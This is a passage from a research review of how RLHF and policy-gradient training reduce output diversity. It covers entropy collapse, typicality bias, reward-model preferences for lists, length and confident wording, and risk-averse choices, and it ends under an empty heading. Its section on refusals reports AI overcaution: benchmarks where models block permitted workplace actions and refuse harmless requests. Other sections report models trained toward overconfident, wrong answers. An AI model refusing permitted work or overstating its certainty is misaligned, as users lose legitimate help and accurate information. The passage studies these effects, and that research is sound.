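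In the researchers' simplest test, one answer had a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the baseline was −1, so even the answer with no reward had a positive advantage. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on that answer, more often with larger steps, and the researchers proved that a policy can go on choosing it forever. They also tested three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, respectively. Some runs settled on the second-best answer when the baseline was the one that minimises noise in the updates, but all 15 runs reached the best answer when the baseline was the policy's average reward.

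These traps arise with natural policy gradient, which makes very large changes when it draws a rare answer. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient does converge in the two-answer case. Natural policy gradient, which in theory preserves the ratio between tied answers, is therefore riskier than the ordinary version when training relies on samples. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that using the average reward as the baseline is enough to make sampled natural policy gradient reach the best policy.

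PPO and GRPO both subtract an estimate of the average reward, which makes them somewhat less likely to settle on a poor answer. This doesn't stop the pun from displacing the one-liner, because both score above average as long as any failures remain. Chung and colleagues found another solution, drawing the training samples from a different policy that gives every answer a reasonable chance. That is easy with three answers, but there are too many possible paragraphs for any policy to give each one a reasonable chance.

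### Translation models whose likeliest words became likelier

The clearest early evidence of this in language comes from machine translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether policy-gradient training teaches a translation model to choose better words or only raises the probability of the words it already favored. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and first simulated a model choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model.

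In one simulation, the correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the model was almost certain of a single word, often the wrong one. The correct word became the most likely within that time only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, the correct word was outside the top three in about half of all contexts.

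Choshen and colleagues then gave every word the same reward of 1, leaving nothing to learn. A single update still lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. With no baseline, a constant reward makes every word the model draws more likely. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%. Nine times in ten the model draws the common word, and the update raises that word's logit by 0.1. One time in ten it draws the rare word, and the update lowers the common word's logit by 0.9. The average change is zero, but most updates favour the common word, and a short run may end before the model draws the rare one.

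The same pattern appeared when they trained a full German-to-English system. The average entropy of its next-word predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward, the score rose to 30.72. Nearly all of the improvement could have come from the system becoming more certain rather than from information in the reward.

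*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes that conclusion. Its experiments varied the temperature during training to make the models more or less certain, but gains in BLEU did not track the changes in certainty. For example, rescaling the rewards improved translations without making the model any more certain than ordinary training did. Still, every version of policy-gradient training it tested generally made the most likely words even more likely, which matches the other study's finding that the probabilities became more concentrated.

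This experiment applies only partly to RLHF. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward would produce no update. Choshen and colleagues also found that their system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant to centre the reward on zero. The result about rare words applies more fully, because current methods still sample from the model they are training.

### The exchange of entropy for reward

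Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relationship between a model's entropy and its performance during training with verifiable rewards. If $H$ is the average entropy of the next token and $R$ is the score on test problems, their formula is

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that they fit to each model's results. As the entropy falls, the score rises, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ when the entropy reaches zero. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, for instance, a model would score 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and at most 50%. The first half of the entropy buys more than the second.

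Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families, using three training algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their total gains in score. If the formula linking entropy to score always held, developers could predict a run's final score from its early stages, and further training would be nearly useless once the entropy was gone.

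The explanation that Cui and colleagues offer is close to the worked step above. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately proportional to

$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely responses also tend to have high advantages. Entropy then falls. It rises when training mostly rewards unlikely responses. In the joke example, the failed joke is both the rarest and the worst answer, and one step lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.99. In Cui and colleagues' runs the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout. A model that has already learned a subject tends to be right when it is confident, so training on correctness keeps confirming its first choices.

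Later work gives more support to the finding that entropy falls during training than to the claim that accuracy improves only if it does. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family with GRPO. In the ordinary run, entropy collapsed, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US school maths contest, rose quickly and then levelled off. In another run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy kept rising and ended higher, although entropy barely fell. Cui and colleagues fitted their formula to runs without such a bonus, so it may describe those runs well, but the ceiling it predicts is not a limit on what the model can learn.

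Jin and colleagues also measured the correlation between entropy and average accuracy on seven tests. It was −0.89 for programming problems, as the formula would suggest. But it was 0.63 for following instructions, where accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was higher, and between −0.15 and 0.42 for the maths tests. The model had trained only on maths, so the two strongest correlations, which had opposite signs, were for subjects outside its training.

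Researchers have traced most of the collapse onto one answer to tokens with positive advantages, which are the ones training rewards. Rewarding a token raises its probability and lowers that of all the others, and the rewarded tokens are mostly ones the model already favoured. Penalising a token shifts probability back to the alternatives.

PPO's limit on each step, which GRPO also uses, makes this worse. The limit, meant to keep training stable, is usually about 20% of a token's current probability, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit from 20% to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that these limits also changed the entropy when the rewards were random, so the limits themselves can influence how varied a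 model's answers become.

Random rewards are a useful test of the covariance formula because they have no connection to how likely a response is. The covariance is therefore zero on average, and the formula predicts that entropy will stay constant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that entropy fell in training with the usual limits. They point out that the formula leaves out these limits and is accurate only for very small steps. Their analysis of a choice between two answers, without limits, shows that noise alone lowers entropy on average when an answer's probability is between 0.176 and 0.824 and raises it outside that range. This is because a push in either direction from near an even split makes the policy less balanced, while near certainty a push back towards the middle adds more entropy than an equal push outwards removes.

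Chen and colleagues also found that lowering a model's entropy does not by itself make its answers better. The practical report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one training run in which entropy held up but accuracy rose and fell, and some others in which low entropy accompanied real improvement. Developers can't tell from next-token entropy alone whether a model has dropped its mistakes or its good alternatives.

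## What audits of preference data and reward models find

The arguments so far concern what training does with a given reward. Answers could also become generic because generic answers earn higher rewards. Researchers test this by auditing raters' comparisons and the reward models trained on them.

### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have encountered them before, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; published at ICML 2026) argued that these habits lead raters to choose the more familiar of two equally good responses when they produce preference data. They call this *typicality bias* and consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse. As a remedy, they propose the prompting method that gives the paper its title.

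The researchers model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is. The next term measures how typical the response is by its log-probability under a base model, since base models learn to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. The weight α is the strength of the bias, with zero meaning no bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt.

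To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the largest base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. The standard error was about 0.07 in both cases.

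These estimates use the average log-probability per token. If one response's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's, an α of 0.57 multiplies that response's odds of getting the higher rating by about 1.8. Most pairs differed by less than that. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. The estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, when the analysis included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

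They also tested five base models on four preference datasets, this time without matching the responses for quality. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses.

### How the bias sharpens a policy

Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward includes α times the log of those same probabilities, the formula becomes

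$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The bias makes the more common of two equally good responses even more common, whereas without it the power is 1 and their ratio stays the same whatever β is. Suppose α is twice β, which makes the power 3, and the reference model tells three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The cubes of these shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 78%, 17% and 5%, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9. With the same power, two equally good jokes that start at 90% and 10% end at about 99.9% and 0.1%.

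The policy therefore becomes both less varied and more typical. This happens even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, because the bias is in the choices themselves. Skobelev and colleagues point out that such effects persist as developers collect more comparisons.

The estimate of 0.57 is based on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't be put into it directly. If raters respond to the average, then among responses of n tokens the power is $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. The table shows how much dividing by n changes the power when α is 0.57.

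| β | Power if α applied to whole responses | Power for 20-token responses | Power for 200-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 29.5 | 3.9 |

On the per-token reading, the bias could severely narrow short jokes but barely affect long answers unless β is very small. These figures assume that the reward model's scores are on the same scale as the HelpSteer fit, and that the reference model's probabilities resemble those of the base model in the audit. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect but not any particular size.

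### Typical or simply better

Correctness was the only other quality that Zhang and colleagues controlled for. When two responses are equally correct, a rater should still find one more helpful if it is clearer, better organised or more complete. Base models also tend to give clear, coherent text a higher probability than muddled text, so α may partly measure a reasonable preference for good writing. Length may also contribute, because the first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, which can make short responses look less typical per token.

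In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found it hard to separate typicality from quality. They wanted pairs of stories from one model that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, but when they scored stories blind for coherence, four of the higher-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while all four ordinary stories got 5.

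They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs overall. HelpSteer's raters may have been reacting to similar faults, although a test with eight pairs and two raters can only illustrate the problem.

The same study is the closest independent test of whether training makes models prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through SFT and DPO, and had each version choose the better story in 200 pairs. In the main estimates, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. But the study used only ten prompts, so the data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the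 pairs that differed most.

This result does not contradict the HelpSteer finding, since human raters could have a bias that these models did not show as judges. But in a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini, model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did. That matters for datasets in which a language model makes the comparisons.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for a related bias, a preference for particular language models' styles. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how much more probable each was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared this with the reward. The correlations could be positive or negative and averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Comparing against the panel removes the typicality common to all the models,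 so the test does not measure typicality bias.

The formula also predicts that, among equally good answers, a trained model will favour the one its reference model already favoured. West and Potts's random-number results fit this, since tuning strengthened the base model's bias towards 7. Janus's results do not, because the favourite number changed, but they came from text-davinci-002, which had not gone through RLHF and is a poor test of a theory about preference data.

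### Length, lists and vague claims

Audits of other surface features can make more controlled comparisons by rewriting a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions had gone through the same kind of editing. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

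The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. In this test, a vague answer makes many general claims, such as that exercise supports health, while a specific one explains that exercise reduces a particular kind of fat. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, so their strong preference for lists largely matched the raters' own.

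Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the human comparisons behind these reward models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs but at +0.36 with the reward model's. The researchers suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

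A preference can have a large effect even if the reward model copies it exactly. If lists themselves caused the 65.5% figure, the Bradley-Terry reward gap would be about 0.64. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that used lists half the time, the best policy would then use them 99.8% of the time. Because the same preference applies to many questions, it could make answers on unrelated subjects look alike, which would lower across-input diversity.

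The evidence on length is more mixed. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, and length alone could not reliably separate the two groups. Models acting as judges can favour longer responses more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, looked at cases where people called a tie and the judge picked a winner. The judges chose the longer response in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. But two of the judges, both small models, favoured long responses slightly less than people did.

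Length also tends to go with quality, which makes it hard to isolate a human bias toward longer answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, yet people chose it only 66.9% of the time. The same people then judged again with the lengths reversed. The paper's simple model assumes that the reversal turns length from an advantage for the better response into an equal disadvantage and changes nothing else. Half of any drop in support is then what length had originally added. If support for the better response fell from 67% to 55%, for example, length would have added 6 points to the original figure and quality 11, on top of the 50% expected from an even split. The paper acknowledges that this calculation cannot separate a bias from real quality, and changing a response's length can easily change what it tells the reader.

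Maths problems avoid some of this difficulty because a wordy answer can be exactly as correct as a short one. Fein and colleagues paired a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, then with a correct one padded to 477 words. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually scored the correct solution higher once it was padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, made more errors when the correct solution was long. The preference for length therefore varies between reward models, and attempts to correct it can overshoot.

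Bharadwaj and colleagues saw similar overshooting when they retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response was labeled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. But their disagreement over lists, where they had already matched people well, rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

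### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Developers often retrain the reward model during RLHF because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the original comparisons. The new comparisons use responses from the current policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this can create a feedback loop. If the reward model overrates stock coffee jokes, the policy produces more of them, and the next reward model is trained mostly on stock jokes. The policy is then trained against that reward model, and the cycle repeats.

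Standard training treats the reward model as fixed at each step. Gauthier and colleagues calculated what a policy would maximise if it also took account of its effect on the next reward model:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal{I}(x,y) \big\rangle$$

The vector $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when retraining gives response $y$ slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which a change in those parameters most increases the policy's average reward. Their inner product is therefore the effect of producing this response on future rewards. In a simplified version, where raters give scores instead of choosing between responses, the extra term is

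$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the response's true value and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If a stock joke has a reward of 3 but is worth only 1, the term is negative, because retraining on accurate ratings would lower the joke's reward. Standard RLHF leaves this term out and pursues the joke while its reward is still high. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*, in which low-quality responses earn high rewards and retraining reinforces the reward model's errors.

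Accurate new ratings should correct a reward model that overrates a joke, so the loop can continue only if something stops the model from learning from them. In a simulation where the true value of each response was known, standard training first moved towards the best response and then drifted away. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and larger reward models did much better.

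The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds. Another small Llama model stood in for human raters, and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. Excluding ties, the model trained with the missing term beat the standard one 63% of the time when the correction could use the simulated rater's preferences, and 55% when it had to estimate them.

These experiments measured the quality of responses but not their variety. The loop could also narrow the range of a model's answers if the reward model overrates familiar ones. The policy would offer raters fewer unusual jokes, so the raters would have fewer chances to show that they liked one.

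### From a biased reward to a changed model

A bias in the data or the reward model is not necessarily what changed the policy. The earlier audit found that all five reward models favoured confident wording, even in wrong answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against one of those reward models, but after ordinary training the policy stated the same level of confidence as before.

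The researchers then added a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The reward model gave confident answers higher scores in both experiments, but the policy became more confident only when training discouraged long answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that audit scores alone cannot show whether a correction will work. They constructed four cases that had the same reward model, correction and audit data but different reference models. In one case, the correction succeeded. In another, it improved the responses but changed an unrelated feature. In the other two, it either shifted the bias to another feature or overcorrected. Every score computed on the audit data was identical across the four cases, even if the auditors knew the true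 reward. The scores could not distinguish the cases because the audit data did not reflect the different mix of responses that each trained policy produced.

Another check is to see at which training stage a model changes. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable their models' stories were to the base model of the other family. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so training on preferences did not make the stories more predictable by this measure. The DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones to OLMo-2's final model, which suggests that DPO moved them towards the family's own style. Typicality bias could still have entered during SFT if the example responses came from models that had already learned from human preferences.

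## Evidence on refusals, hedging and risk-averse choices

Caution and variety in a model's answers can vary independently, so a loss of variety is weak evidence of caution. Researchers measure caution through refusals, expressions of doubt and choices between gambles.

### An objective that ignores risk

RLHF in its usual form maximises average reward, which makes it neutral about risk. If a daring joke scores 3 on half of all requests and −1 on the other half, and the model can't tell in advance which requests suit it, the joke's average reward is 1, the same as that of a safe joke that always scores 1. The objective therefore favours neither. Any push towards caution during reinforcement learning must come from the reward, or from a reference model that supervised fine-tuning has already made cautious.

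Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the objective itself. Their method, RA-RLHF, maximises the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average reward among the worst outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big]$$

Here α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst, and $q_\alpha$ is the reward that separates them from the rest. With α at 0.5, the daring habit scores −1 and the safe one still scores 1, so RA-RLHF would choose the safe jokes.

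A model trained only on its lowest-scoring responses might never learn to produce good ones. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive examples, uses every response at first, and gradually restricts training to the lowest-scoring ones. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. RA-RLHF scored higher than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative and toxic prompts.

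The resulting text was not timid. One review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid. The RA-RLHF model's continuation called the acting fantastic and earned a reward of 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary RLHF model's continuation. The praise contradicted the rest of the review, but the reward measured only sentiment. Avoiding low rewards makes a model cautious only if bold answers earn low rewards.

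### How pooled ratings can favour a bland answer

Disagreement among raters can make the reward favour caution even if no rater values caution for its own sake. Suppose half the raters prefer a bold answer to a bland one by 2 points, and the other half prefer the bland one by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the bold answer 88% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so the bland answer wins 54% of all comparisons.

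The best-fitting reward is then about 0.14 higher for the bland answer than for the other one. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.05, the best policy gives the bland answer about 95% of the time, even though half the raters would strongly prefer the other one.

Pooling can also favour bold answers. If the first group liked the bold answer by 3 points and the second disliked it by 2, the bold answer would win 54% of comparisons and the policy would give it about 95% of the time. Pooling favours the bland answer when the bold one displeases more people than it pleases, or displeases them more strongly. This is plausible for jokes about touchy subjects or blunt personal advice, but it may not hold for a request for an unusual story.

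Pooled comparisons can also favour an answer that is worse on average, because they record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much. If 60% of raters prefer the bland answer by 3 points and 40% prefer the bold one by 5, the bold answer is better by 0.2 points on average. But raters would choose it in only 43% of comparisons, and with β at 0.05 the best policy would give the bland answer more than 99% of the time.

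### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusals result from deliberate policy more than hedging or risk-averse choices do. According to Bai and colleagues, OpenAI did not include harmlessness training in InstructGPT, whereas Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both. How cautious RLHF made the models therefore depended on what the comparisons rewarded.

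The same experiments from 2022 showed how training models to avoid harm could make their answers evasive. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. A reward model trained too heavily on harmlessness would therefore tend to score an evasive reply above a useful one. Because the workers collecting harmlessness data picked the more harmful response at each turn, their conversations contained few examples of a model handling a sensitive request well. Bai and colleagues believed this caused subtle problems in RLHF.

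Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The resulting assistants were very helpful and much less harmful, so they could refuse dangerous requests without becoming evasive in general.

Needless refusals persist in recent models. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether models would let a workplace agent go ahead with an action or hold it back. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models blocked 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have blocked.

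These figures do not show how often users encounter needless refusals, because 51 of the 106 scenarios were designed to provoke them and only 25 to provoke the opposite mistake. The imbalance between the two error rates could also be partly intentional, since a company that considers a harmful action far worse than a delay would accept many unnecessary delays to prevent one harmful action.

Two models can have the same overall refusal rate even if only one of them distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) makes this argument using tests of 19 models on prompts about biological research, some concerning ordinary drug targets and others concerning proteins from pathogens. Suppose half the prompts in a test are dangerous and two models each refuse 30% of all prompts. The first refuses 30% of both kinds, while the second refuses 60% of the dangerous prompts and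 none of the harmless ones. The benchmark uses Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. It is 0 for the first model and 0.6 for the second.

*BioTIER* (2026) similarly combines 398 biology prompts that models should refuse with 144 that they should answer. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 in May 2026 and again on July 2, using the same prompts and grading, to measure any change in their responses. Repeated tests are useful because a company can change the filters or instructions around a model without renaming it.

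Developers now compete to report fewer false refusals in each new generation of models, so they presumably regard many of these refusals as mistakes. For scientific tasks, however, *RefusalBench* points out that no shared evidence supports the claimed improvements. Outsiders also can't tell which training change was responsible for any improvement. In controlled runs by Janiak and colleagues, the PPO model's false refusals rose steeply once it had moved far enough from the reference model, so stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty may prevent some over-refusal.

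### Expressions of doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that tuned models expressed certainty more often than doubt, which suggests that human feedback does not reward every kind of caution. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompt templates. Without special instructions, the models rarely indicated how sure they were. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

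The researchers compared models from different stages of training. OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-002 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, expressed certainty more often than doubt. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. Text-davinci-002 is the model that gave Janus the noncommittal reply about bugs. The difference between it and text-davinci-003 suggests that RLHF caused the change, although OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two releases.

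An open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project suggests one reason language models seldom express doubt. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and expressions of doubt implies that people would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

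The preference data behind this reward model shows a much weaker bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text that expressed doubt. If this means they chose plain text 109 times for every 100 times they chose the doubtful version, the best policy with β at 0.05 would use the plain version 85% of the time, assuming the two versions started equally likely. Training on a reward model that accurately reflected raters' preferences could therefore still remove many hedges.

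Raters may have had good reason to reject some of the hedged responses. In the multiple-choice test, only 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were correct, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If hedged responses in the preference data were also less accurate, raters could have rejected them for their errors. A fair test of whether raters dislike hedging itself would compare equally accurate responses that differ only in how much doubt they express.

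Two other papers also link RLHF to overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF-trained models overstated their confidence on five sets of questions, and that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that RLHF adds to overconfident wording, but it relies on earlier findings, including that plain statements received higher rewards than hedged ones. It also examined expressions of certainty and doubt in four instruction-tuning datasets, and argues that training data can bias how models express doubt.

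Removing a hedge changes how people use an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI assistant's reply. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. In a later version of the experiment, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy recovered to only 86% in the later rounds, compared with 98% when the assistant had instead expressed too much doubt about five correct answers.

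A model can sound confident while avoiding any commitment. Reward models often favour vague answers, which can be almost impossible to get wrong even without words like "perhaps", so counting hedging words would miss this kind of caution.

### Choices between gambles

Economists measure caution by asking people to choose between sums of money and gambles. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave such tasks to 50 language models and found that the models' attitudes to risk varied widely but stayed fairly stable as the sums grew. The researchers then fine-tuned five of the models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not test RLHF.

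In one task, a model has $10 and chooses how much to bet. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15.5 cents on average, so a model that maximized its average winnings would bet all $10. The table shows the largest set of changes, which occurred in an instruction-tuned model from Mistral.

| Task | Before | After |
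|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Amount in shares rather than bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

This model's caution was a side effect, since nobody had set out to make it invest less. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in appetite for risk. That estimate depends heavily on a few models. Mistral's ethics score rose the most, while GPT-4o's was already high and barely changed, as did its appetite for risk. Among the original 50 models, those with better safety rankings tended to be more risk-averse, but safety explained less than a tenth of the variation on the two main tasks.

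Ouyang and colleagues describe the caution as persistent because instructions did not remove it. When told to love risk, the original Mistral model bet $8.16 and the fine-tuned one bet nothing. However, the fine-tuned model responded less to instructions in either direction. When the researchers told it to love risk, be neutral or avoid risk, its scores for investing in shares were 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61. This looks more like the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues observed than a settled dislike of risk. The model's score on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests wider damage. A version trained only on the harmlessness examples still followed the instruction to love risk and bet $9.00, more than the original model.

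An earlier version of the study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), used a different Mistral model and got a different result for harmlessness training. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model trained only on harmlessness examples always called itself risk-neutral, whereas the equivalent model in the 2025 version always called itself risk-averse. Training on all three sets of examples produced caution in both versions. In the earlier version, the fully trained model put only 4% of its money in shares when given return figures from recessions, compared with 43% for the original model. With figures from other periods, the fully trained model put 35% in shares and the original model put in 54%.

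The 2024 version suggests that the reward function used in alignment training may contain an implicit bias towards safety. Such a bias cannot directly explain how the researchers' own fine-tuned models behave, because supervised fine-tuning uses no reward function. Those models may instead have learned a cautious manner from their training examples and applied it to unrelated decisions about money.

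Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 (a large cut) to 1 (a large increase). Mistral's average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full training. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution, but their scoring gives zero both to a prediction of no change and to a reply that the text contains no relevant information. An average near zero could therefore mean that the model had become less willing or less able to make a prediction. Training on honesty alone lowered the average less and made the predictions more informative about later spending.

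Smaller bets also do not show that a model weighs risk the way a cautious person does. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people usually offer only a small amount to play. Most models also made finite offers, and instruction tuning often lowered them. But when the researchers varied the rules or the player's wealth, tuning left most of the models' response patterns unchanged, including ones that differed from people's.

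*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that standard economic formulas for attitudes to risk fit the choices of some instruction-tuned models, but fit those of base models and RLHF-trained models less well. A single risk-aversion score may therefore be a poor predictor of how an RLHF-trained model will choose in a different task.

### Making models averse to risk on purpose

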